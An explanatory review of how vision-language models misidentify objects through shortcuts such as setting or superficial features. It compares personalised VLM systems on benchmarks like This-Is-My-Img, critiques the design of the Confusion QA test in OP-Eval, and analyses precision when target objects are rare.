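# Shortcut reliance in vision-language models and the use of confusing questions to expose object misidentification

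## How vision-language models name objects, and what counts as a shortcut

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. A VLM sometimes misidentifies an object, meaning that it mistakes an object in the picture for a different one. For example, suppose a photograph shows a user's grey mug behind a colleague's red one. The user asks about the grey mug, and the model describes the red one. Researchers look for this error with confusing questions, which ask about one object while drawing on the traits of another. A model that picks the wrong object then gives an answer that researchers can recognise as wrong.

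### From pixels to an answer

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on the field, breaks the work of a VLM into three steps: encode the inputs, reason over the result, decode that into an output. Most current models have three matching parts. The vision encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the patch and its relation to the rest of the picture. A small network called a projector, or connector, converts each vector into the format in which the language model holds words. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the question, as if all of them were words in one long text, and produces the answer piece by piece. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write this as

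p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

where x is the image, q the question and a the answer; E is the encoder, P the projector, emb(q) the question's words as vectors, and f the language model. The semicolon joins the two sequences end to end.

In their own system, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. They trained only the projector. The language model could not process images on its own, but with the projector the system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images. It scored 42.3% without the images, while random guessing would give 12.2%. A model's score without the images is called a blind baseline, and a high one means that the model can answer many of the questions using only their text and its general knowledge.

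In this system, the name of an object seems to come mostly from the vision side. Lee and colleagues traced how the vector for each patch in a picture of a dog on grass would influence the final choice of word. The dog's patches already pointed to "dog" at the twelfth of the language model's 78 layers. A simple classifier working on the projector's output separated object from background with a score of 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the language model's layers added at most 0.03. The language model stayed fixed throughout, so the result may not hold for models whose parts are all trained together. Where it does hold, the language model has little chance to recover a detail the encoder has dropped.

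Encoders drop some visual detail. Many learned by matching pictures to captions, and *From Pixels to Words* (2026) notes that this training favours general meaning over texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *TopoPerception*, warn that an encoder may lose whatever is hard to describe in words. To limit this loss, Qwen3-VL, an open model described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), passes the language model features from three depths of the encoder, so that it receives low-level detail as well as general meaning. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, studied models without an encoder, which feed image patches almost directly to the language model. Within the range they measured, these models needed more training computation to do as well on images as models with an encoder. Chen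 and colleagues expect the gap to close with scale, though late for captioning natural photographs.

### Teaching a model one particular mug

A VLM can name a mug because its training data included many images of mugs captioned with that word, but none of those captions identified a particular user's mug. A personalised model is a VLM adapted or prompted to recognise one user's own objects, pets or people. The user supplies a few reference images of the object, then asks about a new picture, the query image. Researchers often name the object sks, a meaningless string that gives no hint of what it is. An ordinary name can give a hint, since a model asked to find Whiskers will look for a cat.

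The model then has to link the name to the pictures. *Yo'LLaVA* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added sks to the model's vocabulary as a new word, followed by a few trainable vectors that take the place of a description in a sentence of the form "sks is …". Training adjusted only these additions, but it has to be repeated for every new object. *Online-PVLM* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing the vectors directly from the reference images. It also introduced Confusion QA, a test with questions about the traits of a different object in the picture.

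Recognising one particular mug is harder than recognising that an object is a mug. A model can identify the category without using the glaze, the print or a chip in the rim, since these vary from mug to mug. It has little else to distinguish one mug from another, however, and these are the details that an encoder is most likely to lose. A verbal description may not be specific enough to replace them. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a toy that its owner might call a yellow-white plush shaped like a dog, a phrase that fits plenty of other toys.

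A model trained only on pictures containing sks can learn to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows. Even if the training set also includes random pictures without sks, the model may still treat every yellow stuffed animal as sks. The usual remedy is to add hard negatives, which are images that resemble those of the target but don't contain it. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), a paper on robots that handle a user's own belongings, took its hard negatives from the lookalike objects in its benchmark. This prepares a model for those lookalikes, but not necessarily for others.

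### What makes a rule a shortcut

The rule "yellow stuffed animal, therefore sks" is a shortcut because it relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but does not determine it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one small experiment, a network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. It could instead have learned to use shape, or to count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules fit pictures with the original arrangement, so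 testing on more of them cannot show which rule the network uses.

The cue a VLM relies on can be in the question's wording, the object's surroundings, or the object itself. A model that answers "yellow" whenever someone asks the colour of a banana is relying on the wording, and will usually be right but will be wrong about a green banana. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that relied on the surroundings, recognising cows on grass but failing on cows at the beach. A model that takes any red mug for the user's red mug is relying on a superficial feature of the object.

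All of these cues are useful evidence. Grass does make a cow more likely, and if sks is red, a red mug is more likely to be sks than a blue one. The fault is in relying on the cue alone. What counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. Shape is normally a legitimate cue, but it becomes a potential shortcut when a test is meant to measure recognition by texture, because a plain question about the category of an image lets the model use shape instead. Zhou and colleagues, who give this example, note that asking for the category "based on its texture" removes that shortcut.

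### From question-only answers to mined rules

Researchers found shortcuts early in visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about photographs. In 2017 Goyal and colleagues showed that models had learned to rely more on the text than on the picture. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, still date the problem from that finding. In 2018 another group rearranged the data into a benchmark called VQA-CP, in which the usual answers to each type of question differed between training and test. Scores on it kept rising, but Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, doubted that the models had improved as much as the scores suggested. The usual answers in the test set were almost the opposite of those in training, so a method could raise its score by answering "yes" wherever training had favoured "no". The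 benchmark also covered only one shortcut, which was guessing the answer from the type of question.

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched training data for shortcuts in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, a study known by the name of its test, VQA-CE. They reduced each training example to a list of the words in the question, the objects that detection software found in the image, and the answer. An algorithm then searched for combinations of words and objects that often occurred with the same answer, and the researchers kept the rules that were right at least 30% of the time. One rule answers "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training questions that it matched. About 50,000 rules used only words, about 77,000 used only objects, and about one million used both. Many rules overlap, so the total exaggerates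 their variety, but roughly nine in ten combined words with objects, whereas earlier tests had concentrated on wording. The lists could include a mug in the image but not its colour, so superficial features of the object itself could hardly appear in a rule.

To test whether models rely on such rules, Dancette and colleagues collected 63,298 counterexamples, which are questions on which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. A model that follows the rules should do badly on them. The accuracy of a model that received only the question fell from 44.1% on the full set to 11.6% on the counterexamples. UpDown, a common model of the time, fell from 63.5% to 33.9%, and the stronger ViLBERT from 67.8% to 39.2%. The drop alone probably overstates the reliance, since the counterexamples have fewer yes-or-no answers and could be harder for any model. The wrong answers themselves are better evidence.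 For some rules, UpDown and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer every time, even when it was wrong. However, this evidence comes from few questions. One rule about skateboards matched 31 questions in the validation set and failed on only four.

Newer models still have this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the four-option questions from a video benchmark, VideoMME, without the videos, and it answered 58.2% correctly. If it guessed evenly among the options whenever it could not work out the answer, it answered about 44% of the questions correctly without guessing. *CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that some open models identified the elements of a diagram about as well when they could not see it. These results show that a shortcut was available but not how often the models used it, because a model that can answer without the picture may still use the picture when it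 is there.

### Two errors behind one wrong answer

A model misidentifies an object when it mistakes something in the picture for something else. In object hallucination, the model reports an object that is not in the picture without having mistaken anything else for it. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, distinguish the two errors in scene descriptions by nine models from 2017 to 2025. One Gemini model misidentified a lamp on a wall as a second gun, which they call a recognition error. A 2017 model hallucinated a frisbee in a picture that contained no frisbee and nothing the model had mistaken for one.

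The descriptions alone do not show which error occurred, so the researchers asked the newer models follow-up questions. They picked a landmark near the object's likely location, asked whether there was an object there, and then asked the model to name it. If the model gave a real object the wrong name, they counted a recognition error. Both errors were rare in the five most recent models. But the study used only 200 images, and its prompt asked for one sentence that left out objects that didn't help explain the scene. Models that mention few objects have few chances to misname one. The researchers also did not choose images for containing objects that are easily mistaken for others.

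Other papers distinguish hallucination from misidentification differently or don't distinguish them at all. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) defines object-level hallucination as introducing objects that are visually absent. *HalluScope* (2026) groups errors about an object's presence, absence and category together. The gun on the wall fits both descriptions because there was no second gun, whatever led the model to mention it. A rate of "object hallucination" may therefore include many misidentifications.

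The same ambiguity affects questions about a user's belongings. Suppose sks is a red mug with a white star, and the model says that sks is in a photograph when it is not. The photograph might show another red mug that the model mistook for sks. Or it might show no mug, and the model answered from the kitchen setting or from a tendency to say "yes". Distinguishing similar objects better would help in the first case, while reporting absence more readily would help in the second.

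### When a wrong answer reveals its cause

The tennis racket example comes from a question about which sport's field was in the background of a picture. The question-only model answered "baseball". UpDown and ViLBERT, which also had the image, answered "tennis", which was also the mined rule's prediction. The correct answer was "soccer". An accuracy score would show only that all three models were wrong, but the two wrong answers point to different sources of error.

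A wrong answer helps to distinguish between two possible causes only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. If it is equally likely under both, it doesn't help to tell them apart, however often the model gives it. Yes-or-no questions about absent objects, such as those in the POPE benchmark, tend to have this weakness, because the wrong answer is "yes" whether the model misidentified an object or hallucinated one.

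A question about details can reveal more. Suppose sks is again the red mug with the white star, and a photograph shows only a different red mug, with a cat on it. Someone asks the model what is on sks. If it answers "a cat", it has probably mistaken the other mug for sks. If it answers "a white star", it has probably repeated what the reference images show without checking the photograph. "An anchor" fits neither mug and looks like a guess. But "a cat" is ambiguous, because a model could also give that answer by ignoring the name sks and describing the only mug in view.

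## Personalised models that report a user's object when it is absent

Confusing questions are useful only if personalised models mistake other things for the user's object. The simplest way to check is to show a model pictures without the object and ask whether the object is there. In one such test, a system from 2024 answered "yes" for 95% of the pictures that showed the object's usual surroundings but not the object. The way the early systems learned an object partly explains this.

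### Learning an object from a handful of photos

*MyVLM* (Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task of personalising a VLM, and a system of the same name that does this. For each object, the system has a small classifier, called a concept head, that checks whether the object is in the picture. If the head classifies the object as present, the system adds one trained vector to those that describe the image, which steers the language model towards mentioning the object by name. The VLM's parameters stay fixed.

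Alaluf and colleagues added a separate classifier for each target because the VLM's encoder did not clearly separate pictures of the target from pictures of similar objects. They trained each classifier on 4 photos of the target and 150 internet images of the same general kind of thing, so the classifier for one dog was trained against arbitrary other dogs. If the classifier wrongly detects the target, the language model receives the target's vector and will probably describe something in the picture as sks. The paper lists this as a limitation, along with the system's tendency to carry over the surroundings of the training photos. For example, a system trained on a photo of a person in New York may mention New York when it captions a different photo.

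They also gave GPT-4V, then a leading commercial model, one photo of an object and asked it about new pictures. It accepted several lookalikes, including a different cup that also had a blue eye. The lookalikes were visibly different from the targets but would fit the same short description, so the researchers suspected that GPT-4V was matching something close to a description. These few selected examples show that the error happens, but not how often.

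In Yo'LLaVA, the VLM itself learns to answer whether sks is in a photo, without a separate classifier. By default, training uses five reference images and learns 16 vectors. For each object, Nguyen and colleagues also trained it on about 100 random images and about 100 hard negatives. They found the hard negatives by searching LAION, a very large collection of web images, for the closest matches to each reference image.

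Adding hard negatives made the model much more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues measured the average of two rates: how often the model recognised the object when it was present, and how often it correctly reported it absent (its negative accuracy). The original VLM always answered "no" and so scored 50%. Training on recognition questions raised this to 70.7%, adding conversations about the object raised it to 75.4%, and adding hard negatives raised it to 91.4%. Adding hard negatives presumably also enlarged the training set, so part of the gain may come from having more negatives of any kind. Collecting negatives also takes work, and *MMPB* (2025), a benchmark for personalised models, describes the dependence on large negative sets as a drawback of Yo'LLaVA and its successor MC-LLaVA.

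Both systems did well on their creators' photos. MyVLM recognised 96.6% of positives and rejected 90.9% of negatives. The corresponding figures for Yo'LLaVA, on a separate set of 40 subjects, were 94.9% and 89.8%. But the negatives for each Yo'LLaVA subject were photos of the other 39, which included people, pets, landmarks and cartoon characters. A model can reject a photo of a landmark without having learned to recognise a particular plush toy. GPT-4V, given five reference images, rejected 99.8% of these negatives, although it had accepted the lookalike cup.

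Neither training set did much to stop the model from associating the user's surroundings with the mug. The lookalikes came from the web, and the user's kitchen appeared only in photos that also contained the mug. The rule "if this kitchen, then sks" would therefore fit the training data perfectly. A search for similar images may find other kitchens, but not photos of the user's kitchen without the mug.

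### Three kinds of picture without the object

*Personalization Toolkit* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2025) introduces This-Is-My-Img, a test that includes such pictures. Its images come mostly from online videos in which people appear with their belongings, pets and relatives. The 14 targets include Nikki's car, Casey's electric skateboard and Zak's dog Kona. Each target has five reference frames, some of which show it from far away, in poor light or partly hidden. The researchers also took every tenth frame from a separate set of clips and sorted these frames by hand.

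The test has 2,257 positive frames, in which the target is visible, and three sets of negatives. The "other" set pairs each target with frames showing the other targets, for a total of 29,341 pairs. The "hard" set has 631 frames from the target's own clips in which the target is out of view. The "fake" set has ten images per target, which GPT-4o generated to resemble the target in new surroundings but with different specific details.

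Seifi and colleagues ran MyVLM, Yo'LLaVA and their own system, PeKit, on all four sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each set, along with precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right.

| System | Target present | "Other" | "Hard" | "Fake" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyVLM | 88.1 | 14.6 | 4.7 | 54.2 | 8.0 |
| Yo'LLaVA | 87.1 | 84.4 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 42.1 |
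| PeKit | 69.0 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 59.3 | 90.1 |

The "other" images don't show the target, and most show nothing like it, so a "yes" suggests a general tendency to report the target. MyVLM answered "yes" to 85.4% of them, nearly as often as when the target was present. Its precision was 8.0%, barely above the roughly 7% that a system would get by always answering "yes", since about 7% of all the test images show the target in question.

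MyVLM's poor result here is surprising, because it rejected 90.9% of negatives on its creators' photos. The training images may explain the difference. If Seifi and colleagues trained the concept heads in the usual way, the positives were video frames and the negatives were web photos, and a head could have told them apart by the general look of a video frame. It would then accept nearly every frame in the test, whatever the frame showed, but fewer of the generated images. MyVLM did reject many more of the generated images than of the real frames. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the heads used another shortcut, one unrelated to either the object or the room.

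The "hard" frames keep the surroundings and remove the target. Their effect is clearest for Yo'LLaVA, which answered "yes" to 15.6% of the "other" images and 38.1% of the "hard" frames. The target is missing from both, so its appearance cannot explain the difference. Unlike the "other" images, the "hard" frames show the target's room or street, and perhaps its owner. A frame could also happen to contain a similar object, such as a second bag, but there is no particular reason to expect one just because the target is out of view, so the extra errors probably come from the setting. MyVLM also did worse on the "hard" frames, but its rate of false "yes" answers on the "other" images was already so high that the setting could add little.

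The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Three of the 14 targets have no "hard" frames because they are visible throughout their clips. Nikki's car has 184 hard frames, while Casey's friend Marlan has four. Seifi and colleagues average results over targets, so one mistake about Marlan may count as much as dozens about the car.

The fakes instead keep much of the target's appearance and change the surroundings. Each of the three systems accepted between 38% and 46% of them. Here a "yes" is more likely to be a misidentification, since the image contains something that the system could mistake for the target. But there are only 140 fakes, and they differ from the real frames in style as well as content. A system might reject a fake because it looks generated, without detecting that the bag has the wrong buckle, so real lookalikes could be harder to reject.

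### Cutting the object out of its surroundings

PeKit is designed to keep the background from influencing recognition. It uses a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to an object, to outline the target in each reference image. An image encoder called DINOv2 then turns the image into patch vectors, and PeKit averages only those inside the outline, storing one vector per reference image.

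For a query image, another model proposes boxes around anything that might be an object. PeKit averages the patch vectors in each box and compares the result with the stored vectors. It counts the box as the target if

max_k cos(e_k, e_o) > 0.75

where e_o is the vector for the box, e_k is the vector from the k-th reference image, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. If several targets pass, PeKit chooses the closest. It then draws a coloured box on the image and tells the VLM that the thing inside it is called, for example, "Nikki's car". The VLM needs no training for this.

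PeKit was right 96.0% of the time on the "hard" frames, compared with 61.9% for Yo'LLaVA. This supports the idea that the setting caused many of Yo'LLaVA's errors, though the two systems also differ in other ways, including the encoder. Leaving out the background patches should reduce the setting's influence on PeKit but may not remove it, because each patch's vector also reflects the rest of the picture.

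The method does little to help with lookalikes. PeKit scored 59.3% on the fakes, slightly below Yo'LLaVA. This may be partly because DINOv2 works with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a small object covers only a few. Seifi and colleagues found that the vector for such an object may capture little more than its colour or category, in which case PeKit would accept any red mug as the user's.

PeKit also misses the target more often, in 31% of the positive frames compared with 13% for Yo'LLaVA. With pairs of targets, such as Nikki and the car, it found both in 45.4% of the images that contained them, compared with 83.6% for Yo'LLaVA. But on images of other pairs, PeKit was right 99.8% of the time and Yo'LLaVA only 25.0%.

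This trade-off depends on the threshold, which is set at 0.75. A lower threshold finds more targets but also produces more false matches. Seifi and colleagues note that someone looking for their keys may prefer to see several candidates and pick out the right set. They chose 0.75 because it gave the best balance on Yo'LLaVA's photos, and then used it for every target in every test. They also tried setting a separate threshold for each target, based on how similar its reference images were to each other. On Yo'LLaVA's photos, this raised the share of targets found from 91.0% to 92.5%, but precision fell from 74.8% to 66%.

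Which system is better depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. The paper's overall averages are 82.8% for PeKit and 67.3% for Yo'LLaVA, but these count precision as a fifth score alongside the four accuracies. Giving positives and negatives equal weight, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and counting the three negative sets equally gives 78.2% for Yo'LLaVA and 77.0% for PeKit. Equal weights make sense if a missed object is as bad as a false report and the object is present as often as it is absent, but most belongings are not present and absent equally often.

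### When most "yes" answers are wrong

Suppose a user has 100 photos taken around the house, and the mug is in 10 of them. If Yo'LLaVA performs as it did on the positives and the "hard" frames, it will correctly answer "yes" for about 9 of the 10 photos with the mug. It will also wrongly answer "yes" for 38.1% of the other 90, or about 34. Only about 20% of its 43 "yes" answers will be right.

In general,

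precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)(1 − s))

where b is the share of images that show the object, r is the accuracy on those images, and s is the negative accuracy. For Yo'LLaVA in this example, b is 0.10, r is 0.871 and s is 0.619. If the mug were in half the photos, the same system would have a precision of about 70%, even though it would be no better at recognising the mug.

At PeKit's rates, a model answers "yes" for about 7 of the 10 photos with the mug and about 4 of the other 90, so roughly two thirds of its "yes" answers are right. At MyVLM's rates, 9% are right, which is slightly worse than the 10% expected from picking photos at random, because MyVLM answered "yes" more often on the "hard" frames than on the positives.

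The example is deliberately unfavourable because all 90 photos without the mug come from its usual surroundings. If they resembled the "other" images, Yo'LLaVA's precision would be about 38%. But the unfavourable case is realistic, since someone searching their photos for their mug will mostly be looking at pictures of their home.

A model with very high negative accuracy can still make many false reports when the object is rare. On Yo'LLaVA's photos, PeKit correctly rejected 98.7% of the negatives, but its precision was only 74.8%. Each subject appears in about one image in 40, so negatives far outnumber positives.

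### Systems from 2026

The same group later compared newer systems in *Ego* (Seifi, Gardier and colleagues, 2026). One of them, RAP, stores the user's objects, retrieves the three that look most like the query image, and passes them to a VLM that has had extra training on personalised examples. On Yo'LLaVA's photos, RAP found 93.7% of the targets, but its precision was 47.8%. The researchers conclude that the extra training makes it over-predict.

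The extra training is unlikely to be the whole cause, because R2P, a retrieval system whose VLM has no such training, had a precision of only 53.1% on the same photos. RAP also did much better on the This-Is-My-Img targets, where it found 91.3% of targets with a precision of 83.4%, the best balance of recall and precision of any system tested there. The number of targets explains some of the difference. With 40 subjects, a false "yes" on between 2% and 3% of the negatives is enough to bring RAP's precision down to 48%. With 14 subjects, the same error rate would reduce precision less.

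Ego, the new system in that paper, needs no training. It prompts the VLM for keywords describing the target, keeps the parts of the reference image that the model attends to most while generating them, and supplies those parts with each query. With a single reference image, it reached a precision of 77.2% on Yo'LLaVA's photos and found 83.4% of the targets, so it made fewer false reports than RAP but missed more objects. All the negatives in this comparison were images of other targets. The comparison had no equivalent of the "hard" frames, so it cannot show whether the newer systems still rely on the setting.

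Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize Your Large Vision-language Models with In-context Prompt Tuning*, argue that the vectors a system learns for an object still carry information about background and lighting. They therefore compare the vectors from two photos of the same object. The difference should mostly reflect the surroundings, and training penalises the system for relying on differences of this kind. Their system recognised more targets than earlier ones, but for recognition they report only recall, the share of targets found, which does not fall when a system wrongly reports an absent object.

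*ReCoG* (Yu and Kweon, 2026) instead focuses on what distinguishes similar objects, because a description written for one object in isolation may fit similar objects just as well. For example, two black birds can both have a streaked breast. The system shows a VLM each pair of reference images and stores a note on how the two differ. Given a query image, it shortlists the closest candidates, compares them two at a time using the relevant notes, and chooses the one that wins most often.

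Yu and Kweon tested this on 20 bird species, most of them black, with one reference image per species. Telling these species apart requires the same attention to small details as telling individual birds apart. ReCoG chose the right species for 86.3% of the images, compared with 63.8% for R2P, which describes each candidate separately. Most of the benefit seems to depend on the notes. When Yu and Kweon made pairwise comparisons using the separate descriptions, accuracy fell to 41.8%. When they used the notes but judged each candidate on its own, accuracy was 74.0%. The system needs few notes. Using 26 comparisons between the most similar species gave 85.0% accuracy, almost as good as using all 190.

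Yu and Kweon also report a negative accuracy of 99.3% on the birds, but this follows from the 86.3% of choices that were correct. ReCoG always chooses one of the stored species, and every test image shows one of them. A wrong choice therefore counts as one false report among the 19 absent species, and the other 18 count as correct rejections. With 13.7% of choices wrong, negative accuracy has to be 100 − 13.7/19, or 99.3%. It does not show what happens when the picture contains none of the stored objects, where ReCoG would still have to choose one.

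The same kind of confusion affects robots. In *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation*, He, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a VLM to recognise objects for a robot in a set of standard manipulation tasks. When they checked the failures by hand, about 60% of those on one multi-step task came from image recognition, ahead of errors in outlining objects and in writing the robot's code. In many of these cases, the VLM had picked the second-best match. He, Kang and colleagues attribute this to shortcut learning, arguing that the model settles for a partial match without checking all the options. But a model that could not distinguish the objects would also tend to pick the second-best match.

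Their remedy gives some evidence about which of the two explanations is right. They first asked the VLM which images were easiest to confuse and what distinguished them, then asked it to choose the match with those details in mind. Average success across 12 tasks rose from 81.2% to 85.5% when objects appeared in new positions, and by similar amounts with new combinations and new objects. The second prompt included no new pictures, so in some cases the model must have been able to extract the relevant detail but had not used it. The gain is modest, and the extra reasoning step might have helped regardless of its content.

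Most of these experiments used fairly small open models, and He and colleagues' main results come from GPT-4o. The strongest models of late 2026 may well make such errors less often.

### Why ordinary questions miss the error

A system that often reports the wrong object may still answer questions about the object correctly. As Nguyen and colleagues note, a model can give the colour of a dog's coat without knowing which dog it is. On This-Is-My-Img, Seifi and colleagues asked 70 two-option questions about images that contained the target. LLaVA, the VLM on which Yo'LLaVA builds, had learned nothing about the targets and still answered 72.8% correctly. Yo'LLaVA got 67.1% right, four fewer questions. Nguyen and colleagues had found something similar on their own photos, where the untrained model scored 89.9% and Yo'LLaVA 92.9%.

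An ordinary name can also give a model a hint that helps it answer correctly. In a test with video clips and open-ended questions, Seifi and colleagues replaced each target's name with "ENTITY". The accuracy of one model that had learned none of the targets fell from 56.6% to 45.8%.

So a model can answer "What is Lili wearing?" by describing the only dog in view. The question reveals a misidentification only if the picture also contains something that the model could mistake for Lili and that is dressed differently.

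## Confusion QA: asking about another object's traits

Bai and colleagues designed Confusion QA for pictures in which the answer could come from an object other than the target. The test is part of OP-Eval, the benchmark they published with their personalised model, Online-PVLM. They had noticed that many VLMs readily mistake other objects for the target, which they attributed to reliance on superficial features. They define a confusing question as one about a trait that only another object has, so a model that has found the target should choose none of the specific answers.

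### The pictures in OP-Eval

OP-Eval covers 1,292 targets, both objects and people, with more than 30,000 question cases. Nearly 14,000 of these are captioning cases, in which the model has to mention sks when it describes the picture. More than 11,000 are question-answering cases, including the confusing questions. The rest are identification cases, in which the model has to say whether sks is in the picture. Bai and colleagues took the negatives for the identification cases from Bing image search.

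They also sorted the pictures into six categories by how much the target stands out, using the average of ratings from two people and GPT-4o. The categories range from pictures where the target is the only subject to pictures where it is absent or in the background. For each target, they used the six pictures in which it stood out most as reference images and the rest as query images. Query images are therefore more likely to contain other things that a model could mistake for the target.

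Identification accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the reference images. In a side experiment, Bai and colleagues used reference images in which the target was hard to pick out, and accuracy fell from 75.21% to 12.64%. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would give about 50%, so the models must have leaned consistently towards the wrong answer, perhaps by answering "no" to nearly everything. A few cluttered photos may therefore do little to define a target.

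### From a photograph to a misleading question

GPT-4o first describes the target from its reference images in up to 200 words. It then receives a query image containing the target and at least one other object, and describes the other objects in up to 300 words, giving their shape, size, colour or category and their position relative to the target. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 uses the pictures and both descriptions to write a multiple-choice question. Bai and colleagues instructed o1 to write questions that a model cannot answer correctly without finding the target. They also told it to make every specific option wrong, so the correct answer is always "None of the above", which makes scores harder to interpret. Two people then check each question.

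This procedure depends on GPT-4o finding the target in the query image, which is the ability being tested. If GPT-4o mistakes another object for sks, it will list the real target among the surrounding objects. The question could then include an option that is true of sks, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong for a correct answer. The human check should catch such cases, and o1 has the reference images to compare. But Bai and colleagues do not report how many questions the checkers corrected or rejected, or how well people do on the finished test. They report that the annotations agreed closely with the outputs of language models, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if the models share a mistake.

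### The doll and the earphone box

In the published example, sks is a pink doll, and the query image also shows an earphone box. The question asks for the brand of sks, with the options "SONY", "HUAWEI", "SAMSUNG" and "None of Above". The model chooses "SONY", the brand on the box.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the model mistook the box for sks. That is a reasonable reading, but the two objects look nothing alike, so a model that confused them can hardly have compared the picture with the reference images. The model may instead have found the doll, seen no brand on it, and answered "SONY", the only brand name in view, because the question assumes that sks has a brand. In that case, it accepted a false premise without misidentifying either object.

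A correct answer is also ambiguous. A model could infer from the reference images alone that the doll's brand is unlikely to be Sony, Huawei or Samsung, and choose "None of Above" without finding the doll in the query image or even looking at that image. The question therefore does not quite meet the requirement Bai and colleagues set for o1.

### Different questions under one name

The instructions to o1 include three sample questions, none of which works in quite the same way as the question about the doll.

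One sample question is about the main colour of the object in front of sks when nothing is in front of it. Bai and colleagues label this a false attribute, although the false premise is a relation between objects. If sks is a red mug with a blue mug behind it, a model that misidentifies the blue mug as sks will answer "red", because the red mug is in front of the blue one. But a model that correctly identifies the red mug may answer "blue" because it confuses "in front" with "behind", or because it names the nearest other object. A wrong answer could therefore come from poor identification or poor spatial judgement, and the colour given helps distinguish between them.

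The sample question for a conflicting location asks on which side of sks there is an object containing red, when sks itself is the red object. If the blue mug stands to the left of the red one, a model that mistakes the blue mug for sks will answer "right", because the red mug is on that side of the blue one. However, the trait in the question belongs to the target rather than the competing object, which reverses the stated design. A model that guesses between "left" and "right" would also answer "right" half the time.

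The last sample question makes a category error by asking what kind of kitchen item sks is, when sks is a toy. If the picture contains a kettle and "kettle" is one of the options, this works like the question about the doll, because it borrows the competing object's category. But the instructions do not require the picture to contain a kitchen item. Without one, the model has no kitchen item to mistake for sks, and a wrong answer would mostly reflect the question's false premise. The question also shares the doll question's other weakness, since the reference images alone show that sks is not a kitchen item.

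The brand question uses a competing object's trait, while the category question does so only when the right kind of object is present. The location question can expose a misidentification in a different way, as can the question about what is in front, though less reliably. Bai and colleagues do not report how many questions of each kind the test contains, so a Confusion QA score is an average over an unknown mix.

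### The experiment on ten targets

Bai and colleagues tested whether the confusing questions add anything by giving a model questions about ten targets, once with the reference images and once without. They describe the model only as a conventional VQA model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | With reference images | Without reference images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.11 | 80.00 |
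| Confusing | 57.66 | 20.18 |

They describe the model's score on ordinary questions without the reference images as nearly full, and conclude from the contrast that the confusing questions effectively mitigate hallucination. Questions cannot make a model hallucinate less, so they presumably mean that the confusing questions are harder to score well on by guessing. The table gives some support for that.

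The two rows are not directly comparable, though, because the questions seem to have different numbers of options. Bai and colleagues asked for two options when they generated ordinary questions, but the published confusing question has four. Random guessing would therefore score 50% on ordinary questions and 25% on confusing ones. If the model picked an option at random whenever it could not determine the answer, it answered about 90% of the ordinary questions without guessing when it had the reference images, and about 60% when it did not. "Nearly full" overstates the second figure. The same correction gives about 44% for the confusing questions with the reference images, so the gap between the two kinds of question remains large.

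The 80.00% score still shows a weakness in the ordinary questions. This baseline is blind only in that the model lacked the pictures that define sks; it still had the query image. The model could therefore answer many of the questions by describing whatever stood out most in that image, as was also possible with the photos that Nguyen and colleagues used.

### When sks is undefined

The 20.18% in the other row, the most striking number in the table, has little to do with recognition, because sks is a meaningless string without reference images. A person who saw the doll and the earphone box and had to name the brand of "sks" might well say Sony. "None of Above" is correct only because the question writer uses sks to mean the doll, and the model has no way to know that.

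The competing objects may not have misled the model in this condition. With four options, its 20.18% accuracy is close to the 25% expected from random guessing. If 20.18% is the share of questions answered correctly, the smallest set that gives this figure has 109 questions, 22 of them correct. In a set of that size, a result five points below 25% could easily occur by chance. Showing that the competing objects misled the model would require counting how often it chose each wrong option, but Bai and colleagues report only accuracy.

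Another benchmark shows that the value of such a guess depends on the pictures. *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Baid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on everyday objects in first-person videos. In one task, a model received up to five reference images of an object, such as "my bottle", and had to say whether that object appeared in a video. Where possible, the videos without it showed a different object of the same kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.64% without the reference images, about the same as random guessing, and 82.14% with all of them.

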